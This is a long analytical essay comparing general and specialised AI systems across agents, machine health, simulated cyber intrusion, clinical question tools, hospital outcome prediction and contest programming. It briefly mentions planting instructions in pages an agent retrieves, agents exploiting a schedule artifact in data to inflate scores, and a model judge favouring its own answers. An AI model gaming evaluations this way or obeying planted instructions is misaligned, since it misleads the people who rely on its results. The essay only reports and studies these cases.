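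They concede more to critics who say that agents bring failures of their own. A search may return the wrong document, a tool may give a wrong result, and errors can compound over several steps. They reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas a plain model's invented answer comes with nothing to inspect. They also expect the checking step to catch many errors before they spread.

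This reply is convincing where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with code that can be run against tests. It is less convincing where a model checks its own reasoning, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may also affect the check. An opponent can also attack the loop, for instance by planting instructions in a page the agent will retrieve. Wang's group lists this among the unsolved problems.

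### The case for learning that never stops

An agent could look up every missing fact and still keep repeating the same mistake, because looking something up does not require remembering anything. The argument for continual learning is therefore a separate one, and in some ways stronger. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named it the big world hypothesis in 2024. They hold that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent cannot store the best response to every situation and does better to keep adjusting an approximate response to its current situation.

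This can pay even where the rules of the world never change. Imagine a region where it rains on 90% of days in the wet half of the year and 10% of days in the dry half. A forecaster with room for one fixed prediction, "rain" or "dry", is right half the time. Another also has room for only one prediction, but resets it each day to the previous day's weather. Apart from the days when the season turns, it is right with probability

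$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82.$$

A forecaster with enough capacity to also store the calendar is right 90% of the time. Continual adjustment makes up for much of the missing capacity, but adding capacity improves accuracy more.

The dispute is over whether growing computing power will eventually provide enough capacity. Javed and Sutton doubt it, partly because more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to learn. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and others, which is that models, as they grow, converge on a common representation of the reality behind their data. If that is right, an agent trained in rich enough simulations should cope with the real world without further learning, though it would presumably still need to be told about recent events.

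*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the hypothesis precise by treating the agent as part of its environment. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours' states. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so in principle a region of it could run a learning agent. However large that agent was, the grid around it would have more capacity.

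They score an agent by what they call interactivity, which is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. By this measure, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But they designed the measure to capture continual adaptation, so the result does not show that a program for coding invoices would lose much if it stopped learning. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind nearly all current AI, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew, but they can compute only linear functions.

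Language models have learned mainly from what people wrote. Silver and Sutton argue that the most useful part of this material is running out, and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable outcomes. A fitness assistant, for example, would learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, whereas today an expert might rate its advice without seeing the effects. They warn that a fixed system can become poorly adapted when the world changes, as in a pandemic, while a learning agent could notice and adjust.

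Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It shows how much a system can learn from experience when a program can judge every attempt. Few jobs provide such clear feedback. A user's heart rate, for example, responds slowly, and to many things besides the assistant's advice. Silver and Sutton also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. They think people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step as signs of trouble appeared, but they offer no guarantee that this would work.

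### Does adaptation require a specialist?

Little in these arguments favours narrow systems. None of the four properties of an agentic system concerns its domain, and a specialist with fixed parameters and no tools also has a coverage ceiling, very likely a lower one than a general model's. Silver and Sutton want to combine learning from experience with the breadth of today's language models. The big world hypothesis gives some support to narrow systems, because an agent with limited capacity can represent a smaller part of the world more fully. But an agent can also deal with limited capacity by changing what it knows as its situation changes, as Javed and Sutton recommend.

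A frontier model with search, tools and a memory of its earlier work may already be agentic by Wang and colleagues' definition. It can recognise that a question concerns recent events, search for the answer and test its own code. It may not meet the condition that one of its responses must update parameters. Read strictly, this condition excludes any model whose parameters stay fixed between releases. But the paper's list of possible responses describes self-adaptation as an update to the parameters or to the prompt, so a memory that adds notes to the prompt would qualify. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation in context as learning. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any deployed system meets all four conditions.

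Memory alone can improve a fixed model considerably. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested models with fixed parameters and an external memory made by their own company. Each model handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After a failure, the model received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with the memory and 24.8% without it. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, improved to 1.6 times its baseline when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times with the corrections. Because the same requests were repeated, these gains mostly reflect familiar cases.

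*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. The study gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no record of earlier tasks. The best method of keeping past attempts in its prompt raised this to 49.4%, and training its parameters as well raised it only to 51.6%. However, when the model had past attempts to copy from, it often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The extra training partly restored inspection and checking.

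Notes in a prompt also lose information over time. Many coding assistants summarise their notes when space runs short, and later summarise the summaries. In tests reported in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), such a memory retained 36.8% of its knowledge after three rounds of summarising, compared with 80.4% for knowledge trained into the parameters. Changing the parameters creates a different problem. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the system loses its certification, because every test report and safety review refers to the exact file that the developer released. A growing memory does not fully avoid this problem, since it also changes what the system does.

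Even if a fixed model is not enough, it does not follow that we need specialists. One copy of a general model can learn about a particular bank or code repository while other people's copies stay unchanged. That copy's behaviour becomes specialised there without anyone having to build a separate specialist from scratch.

### General agents that build a model for each machine

A general system can also produce specialists. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) studied this in machine health, where engineers use sensor readings to detect faults or predict how long a part will last. The researchers made 58 tests from 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries and aircraft engines. Each test held back certain machines or operating conditions. An agent had two hours to study labelled data from the remaining machines and deliver a working program,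 which the researchers ran on the hidden cases.

If $E$ is the program's error and $B$ the average error of two simple models that nobody had tuned to the task, the score is

$$S=100\max(0,\,1-E/B).$$

A score of 43 thus means the program removed 43% of the baseline error. The comparison included automated machine learning (AutoML), which searches through standard methods and settings without a language model. It also included time-series foundation models (general models for sequences of measurements) that were fine-tuned on each test.

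| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as agent | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 as agent | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as agent | 36.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna as agent | 30.8 |
| AutoML with generic signal features | 18.7 |
| Agents small enough for local hardware | 14.3 and 16.5 |
| AutoML without those features | 11.6 and 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned time-series foundation models | 11.2 and 12.5 |

The comparison with published methods covered only four of the datasets. Astra read 20 papers and implemented their methods, and only 6 of the 30 implementations beat its own design. The best published methods beat Astra's design on two of the four datasets. Astra produced both its own design and the implementations it was compared with, and another language model judged whether those implementations were faithful to the papers, so the result depends on how well both models did this work.

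Accuracy on unseen machines was also much lower than some papers had reported. Three methods for diagnosing bearings had reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%, but the implementations reached only 58% to 67% when the researchers held out one whole bearing for each class of fault. The researchers understood this to be the papers' own test, but they could not obtain the original data split to check.

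To find out where the advantage of the best agent, Astra, came from, Chen and colleagues gave agents written plans of each other's designs, each a few hundred words long and without code. Luna's score rose from 31.0 to 36.8 with Astra's plans, while Astra's fell from 44.2 to 31.5 with Luna's, close to Luna's own score. When the agents had to write their plans before seeing any data, the choice of plan made a difference of only about 1.5 points. Astra's advantage therefore came mostly from trying out designs on the data for each machine.

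These results support parts of both positions. The programs that worked best were narrow, and the general models that made predictions directly did poorly, although the researchers fine-tuned them with one fixed procedure and more careful tuning might have helped. But general frontier models built the narrow programs. Goldfeder and colleagues hope for something similar, a fast learner that becomes whatever specialist a task needs, but the learner here was a broadly trained language model of the kind they criticise. The study provides no evidence about learning after release, since the researchers sealed each program before running it. It also assumes labelled data from similar machines, which a factory with a new kind of machine would not have.

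Agents that specialise quickly can also learn flaws in the data. In one dataset on air-handling units in buildings, the people who collected the data had introduced faults on the same schedule in every unit, so the time alone predicted the fault. Most of the frontier agents found and used this pattern, which raised their scores because the hidden test units followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores as high as 86 fell to about 18 or less.

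The average score also understates the worst failures, because the formula counts any program that does worse than the baseline as zero. Astra delivered such a program in 8.6% of the tests. If scores can go down to −100, Astra's average drops to 33.8 and Kimi K3 leads with 37.7, though the difference is within the noise. An engineer who cares most about avoiding a badly wrong prediction could reasonably prefer Kimi.

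### Agents on an unseen network

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared general and trained agents more directly. The agents played the intruder in a simulated company network and succeeded if they reached a set goal within 100 steps. Most had trained on five versions of the network. The test used a sixth, with the same structure but new computer addresses.

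One agent was a language model, gpt-oss-120b, which worked from a prompt and had no training in the simulator. Another learned in terms of the roles computers play, so new addresses affected it little. Two used meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new situation with a little further training. Only these two could change their parameters on the new layout before the scored attempts.

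| Agent | Trained in the simulator | Parameters updated on the new layout | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | No | No | 95% |
| Role-based learner | Yes | No | 65.5% |
| Language model with fine-tuned action classifiers | On recorded runs | No | 51.6% |
| Meta-learning, MAML method | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Random choice | No | No | 6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, hand-made features | Yes | No | 2–3% |
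| Meta-learning, Reptile method | Yes | Yes | 3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, text encoding | Yes | No | 0% |

The agent in the last row had won every time on its five training layouts, but its training became useless when the addresses changed. That change would hardly trouble a human expert. The language model succeeded in 250 of 263 attempts, so the new addresses were probably not unusual to it. This fits the argument that many tasks are unfamiliar only to narrow systems.

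The gap between 95% and 65.5% does not show that fixed models beat adaptive ones, because the role-based learner, the best of the agents trained in the simulator, did not learn during the test. Its result was largely due to researchers who had anticipated the shift and decided in advance that addresses should not matter. Designers often cannot anticipate such shifts.

The evidence on adaptation is mixed. The MAML agent and the standard agents with hand-made features used the same description of the network, but MAML succeeded 40% of the time and the standard agents 2–3%. Updating on the new layout may explain much of that difference, but MAML also had 20 times as many training episodes. Reptile had the same description, amount of training and chance to adapt as MAML, yet it did no better than the standard agents, so the ability to learn in use was of little value without an effective learning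 method.

The 95% figure also comes from a single layout. The language model's results varied considerably across the five layouts the other agents trained on, even though only the addresses differed. To judge how such a system would do on its own network, a company would need results from many more layouts, including some with a different structure.

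## Answering doctors' questions: general models against clinical tools

Doctors already choose between general models and products built for them. Two of the best-known products are OpenEvidence, which verified clinicians in the United States can use for free, and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Both combine a language model with retrieval from medical publications, though the companies keep the design details secret. Two studies from June 2026 compared such tools with frontier models and got opposite results.

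Specialised training had a clear advantage while all language models were small. According to *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), models trained on medical text, such as PubMedBERT, performed well for their size until larger general models overtook them. GPT-3.5, with no special medical training, scored at or near the pass mark on US medical licensing exam questions. A year later, medical products with retrieval were still ahead on practical questions. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), clinicians graded answers to 50 questions and judged 2% to 10% of the general models' answers relevant and based on evidence, compared with 24% of OpenEvidence's.

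### The study that favoured general models

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported that clinical tools had lost their advantage over general models. The revised version, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The systems answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which resemble those in the medical licensing examination, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring rubrics. The general models scored higher on both.

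The NYU group added the most useful part of the study because a reviewer objected to the first version. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, that version relied heavily on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and used an OpenAI model as the only grader, while another OpenAI model was among the top performers. Both benchmarks were also public, so the general models might have been trained on the questions. The group replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies. It also collected 100 queries that clinicians had sent to the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care.

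Twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They produced 1,800 sets of ratings, including those for Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, which was added for comparison.

| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Queries refused |
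|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All the significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the NYU group concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge.

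UpToDate's low average may largely reflect its refusals. If physicians gave every refusal the lowest score, UpToDate's other answers would average about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall average. A doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere, so a refusal is usually much less serious than a wrong dose.

The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucination (invented facts). This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because 100 queries can easily miss a rare failure. A system that gave no harmful answers in 100 queries could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The physicians' notes on low-scoring answers also suggest that the systems may differ. The NYU group sorted 101 of these notes by type of error and found that 12 of OpenEvidence's answers had left out safety-critical information, compared with 4 each for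 GPT and Claude and 2 for Gemini. However, the notes were optional, and the group chose its categories after reading them.

### How far the physicians agreed

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement by comparing the disagreement observed between raters, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Agreement between the physicians' scores was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The NYU group pointed out that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point, but this is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when most scores are 3 or 4.

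The ranking of the systems is more dependable than any single score, because each average combines 300 sets of ratings, which cancels out much of the random disagreement. All 12 physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But averaging does not remove a preference the raters share. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that frontier models would have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational.

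### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the NYU results appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The group published its results as a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), within two weeks of the request. The comparison used Real-POCQi, a set of 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in the second week of June. A language model had lightly reworded the queries to remove identifying details.

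The study recruited 149 physicians and gave them questions from their own specialties. Each physician saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose the better one, or called them about equal, on five qualities. The main measure was the win difference,

$$\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

which runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. The main analysis, in which physicians saw the answers without citations, gave these results, in percentage points:

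| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence had a clear lead, but physicians often saw little difference in accuracy. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, so about 40% were ties. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians rated "much better", OpenEvidence's margin of wins over losses on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

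Physicians' familiarity with OpenEvidence and the length of the answers explain part of the result. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts gave it a win difference of 33.8 points on accuracy, compared with 22.6 among those without accounts. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 points in those comparisons and slightly positive when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence also did better when its answer was longer, but it was still ahead when its answer was shorter.

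Some of the ratings are hard to interpret. Physicians in the main analysis rated source quality and verifiability without seeing any citations, and their agreement on verifiability was barely above chance. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which is enough time for a specialist to notice a familiar mistake but not to look up many facts, so the accuracy scores partly reflect informed impressions.

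### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real queries from people who already used one of the competing kinds of system, and that kind won both times. NYU's clinicians had chosen to ask GPT, while the physicians in the second study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but prefers a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

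Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, suggested to Palmer that query length also mattered, saying that NYU's queries were short and those sent to OpenEvidence were far longer. However, Feng and colleagues printed 20 randomly chosen OpenEvidence questions, and none is longer than about 30 words. One was about what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

The source of the queries cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, language models applied the rubrics, and OpenEvidence scored below the general models. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence was ahead by 14.1 points on accuracy. The samples differed, but how the researchers obtained and judged the answers probably mattered too.

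The NYU group had to type each question into the clinical tools' websites and collect the answer by hand, while it queried the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Feng's group used an API for OpenEvidence as well, because copying text from its website can damage the formatting or cut the answer short, and then displayed every answer in the same layout. This difference in method may partly explain why OpenEvidence scored so badly on clarity at NYU. The researchers there kept each system's own format because, they argued, format is part of what a clinician experiences. That is reasonable if the copied answers looked as they did on the website.

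The two studies also scored some different qualities. NYU's physicians rated clarity and safety, while Feng's rated source quality and verifiability, which may favour a product designed around medical references. Both groups rated correctness and completeness, but they reached different rankings.

Updates to OpenEvidence could explain some of the change. The same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in both studies and went from beating OpenEvidence to losing to it. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU group ran its private queries, and June. The NYU study also gave the general models a further advantage on MedQA and HealthBench by comparing their February 2026 versions with clinical tools' answers from as early as September 2025.

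### Contamination, money and the companies' objections

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU study. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, argued that the general models had seen the benchmark answers in training, while his company had chosen not to train on them. This is a serious objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it does not affect the 100 private queries, and the NYU group had come to treat the physicians' ratings of those queries as its main evidence. MedQA is also now of little use for comparing good systems. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on it, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

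OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that his group had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required. The company also complained that the group had not explained how it chose the queries. Blind rating protects against favouritism by the raters, but not against a biased choice of queries.

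OpenEvidence had at least as strong an interest in the second study. It helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng's group planned the statistics in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but they cannot correct for who answered the email or which questions doctors bring to OpenEvidence.

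Wolters Kluwer raised narrower objections, calling the NYU sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, added that language models used as graders "tend to reward family resemblance". Feng's group found some evidence for this when it had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Combining the three models' judgments gave a correlation of −0.07. Yet the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so a preference for related models did not decide first place.

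Keeping queries private prevents models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Feng's group published its questions, answers and ratings, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since reused all 620 questions to study how models judge medical answers. Future models may train on those questions, which would make the set less useful as a test of unseen queries.

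The reversal suggests that differences between products and testing methods are at least as large as any general advantage of one design. The clinical tools are also not specialists in the sense that AlphaFold is, because they too are built on language models. Neither study measured what happened to patients.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

A third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), tested for dangerous advice using 1,100 tasks based on cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts made 12,747 assessments of 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. This let the researchers count both harmful and missing recommendations as errors.

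Palmer reports results from a July 2026 update. Four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. UpToDate was not included. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The benchmark may have detected a difference that the NYU study's harm flag missed, because an answer can leave out an urgent test without containing any harmful statement. But the NYU ratings also included a broader safety score, so the two studies still conflict to some extent.

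In the same study, the general models did better when several AI agents worked together. In a trial with 101 physicians, AI assistance helped more than conventional references did, but the physicians often ignored valuable recommendations and still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. For a hospital, getting doctors to notice good advice may matter as much as choosing between products.

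### When retrieval makes an answer worse

Clinical companies present retrieval as protection against invented facts, but Oermann told Palmer that it can also fetch the wrong references. For example, a search might return a guideline for adults when the patient is a child, and the model might follow it even though it would have answered correctly without the search. A relevant document can also be incomplete, so a model that follows a paper about a drug's benefits too closely may leave out a warning it would otherwise have included.

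The balance between the answers that retrieval corrects and those it spoils depends on how good the model already is. If a model alone is right with probability $a$, and retrieval corrects a fraction $g$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $h$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=g(1-a)-ha.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that retrieval corrects half of a model's wrong answers ($g=50\%$) and spoils a tenth of its right ones ($h=10\%$). It then raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 60% by 14 percentage points, but lowers that of a model that starts at 95% by 7 points, because the stronger model has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 83%. A stronger model may also be better at ignoring bad documents, which would reduce $h$, so retrieval does not necessarily become harmful as models improve. But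 a search system that helped the models of 2024 could make those of 2026 less accurate unless it improves too.

The two opposing studies both compared clinical products that search medical literature with frontier general models that search the web, so neither directly tests whether retrieval improves answers. Google's AI Overview also draws on search results and scored about the same as OpenEvidence at NYU, so access to documents does not guarantee a better answer. A proper test would give the same model the same questions with and without retrieval, but outsiders can't do this with the clinical tools because their designs are secret.

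Genuine references are only a partial safeguard, because retrieval can find a real paper that doesn't support the tool's claim. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the tool's claims.

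### Predicting what will happen to a hospital's patients

Hospitals also need predictions that no textbook contains, such as which patients will soon return or which claims an insurer will reject. On these tasks, several of the NYU researchers, including Oermann, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to their *Nature Medicine* study. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small specialist models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes from NYU Langone and 627 billion tokens of internet text.

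The researchers first trained the models on notes covering more than 11 million patients between 2003 and 2023, then fine-tuned them on notes with known outcomes. The five tasks were to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic illness and insurance claim denial. The test notes came from 2024, after all the training data, so the test included a real change over time.

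The study measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, $x^+$, than to one who did not, $x^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x^+)=s(x^-)\big).$$

Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report these averages over the five tasks:

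| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on hospital outcomes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% |

Lang1's lead of almost 26 points over GPT-4o combines the effects of training on the hospital's notes and training on known outcomes. Comparing Lang1 with general models that were also fine-tuned is fairer. Its lead was 12.8 points over one of the same size and 4.7 points over one 70 times larger. The researchers could fine-tune the larger model only by training a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning might have narrowed that gap.

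The general models were also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because the researchers could not read its probabilities directly. Instead, they asked it each question ten times and counted its answers, which allows only 11 different scores on a yes-or-no question and leaves many patients tied. The result is good evidence that a small specialist beat those models in the form hospitals could use at the time. It is weaker evidence about how a current frontier model would compare, especially one fine-tuned on the same records.

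Lang1 stayed close to chance on the five tasks throughout its first stage of training, which used the hospital's notes, although its reading comprehension improved. It learned to predict outcomes only when the researchers trained it on labelled examples. The earlier training on notes made each labelled example more useful. With 100 examples, Lang1 was up to 17.9 points ahead of a model of the same size with extra training on published biomedical text.

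Lang1 also did not need a separate specialist for each task. One version fine-tuned on all five tasks scored an average of 0.4 points lower than five versions fine-tuned separately, while the general Llama model of the same size lost 10.4 points in the same comparison. This supports the argument that related tasks can share a network with little loss of performance, provided that the network's earlier training suits them.

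Lang1 also worked on readmission records from another hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A version fine-tuned on the Boston records did only 1.2 points better than one fine-tuned on New York's. The comparable Llama model did worse whichever hospital's records it trained on. This is only one external test, at another large hospital in the north-eastern United States, and a rural clinic or a hospital abroad might differ much more from the New York hospital.

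### Public knowledge and private records

These tasks differ from the earlier ones mainly in where the relation between input and answer, $P(y\mid x)$, is recorded. Researchers and medical societies have written about whether a pregnant patient should take oral fluconazole, and a good answer in New York is usually a good answer in Boston. A general model can learn it from public text or find it by searching. But whether an insurer will reject a particular claim depends on contracts, paperwork and habits that nobody publishes, and searching the web will not supply thousands of past claims with their outcomes.

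Predicting deaths in hospital, the one exception among the five tasks, fits this explanation. DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% without fine-tuning, only 1.7 points below Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death resemble those in published case reports, so the general model had already learned much of what it needed.

However, Lang1's success in Boston suggests that much of what it learned in New York holds at other hospitals too. The missing knowledge may therefore be common to many hospitals rather than local, but it appears only in private records. A general model could also learn it if hospitals shared those records with its developers, though privacy is a strong reason not to. Jiang and colleagues claim that keeping the data in-house is one advantage of their small model, which cost about $180,000 in computing to train.

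Other tasks require a patient's record but not statistics from thousands of other patients, so a general agent can look up what it needs. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues tested agents in a simulated record system, where they had to find information and place orders. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 46.3% of single attempts, but it completed only 28.0% of tasks on all three attempts. Access to the right record is therefore not enough, and a hospital could not yet leave such work to the agent unsupervised.

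### Updating a medical device after approval

A model such as Lang1 will become outdated as treatments and insurers' rules change, and retraining it raises the question of who checks the new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate clinical reference tools such as OpenEvidence, according to Palmer, but it does regulate software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The manufacturer of such software normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

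A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

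For the stroke program, the plan might allow retraining every six months on scans from additional hospitals. It could require each new version to detect at least as many strokes as the old one on a separate set of test scans, without raising more false alarms. If a version passed, the manufacturer could release it without another application; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. Teaching the program to detect brain tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

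The guidance allows a plan to include automatic updates, even ones that differ between hospitals, but it recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Such a plan suits a specialised agent whose developers know roughly how its data will change. It is much harder to write for a general agent that learns from every user, because the manufacturer would have to describe in advance what the agent might learn and how to test it.

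## Contest programming and mathematics: specialised systems against general ones

An automatic judge scores programming contests by running each program on hidden tests and awarding points for correct output. This avoids the frequent disagreements among the physicians who graded medical answers. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) uses such contests to compare a specialist with the general models before and after it. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the general model o1 to reason at length before answering. It turned o1 into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's next general model, o3, outperformed o1-ioi.

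### How OpenAI specialised o1-ioi

OpenAI first gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, which improved its C++ and taught it the contest's submission format. It then added a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit. Each IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, the procedure had five steps:

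1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs, and others to check that each input obeyed the subtask's rules. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
3. The system put programs in the same cluster if their outputs matched on every input, since they were probably versions of the same solution.
4. It ranked the clusters by a learned estimate of quality and by their results on the public and model-written tests.
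5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, and lowered a cluster's score after each submission from it.

OpenAI tuned the scoring weights on problems from earlier olympiads. It later ran o3 on the same 2024 problems with a much simpler method. It gave o3 each problem whole, had it write 1,024 programs for each, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

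| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 395.64 |

The procedure accounted for 57 of o1-ioi's 213 points in the live contest, where the model placed at the 49th percentile. The result with 10,000 submissions shows that its candidates already included enough correct programs for a gold medal, so its main weakness was in identifying the correct ones.

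o3 had learned to do some of this checking itself. Where a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' answers on small cases. According to OpenAI, this strategy emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it.

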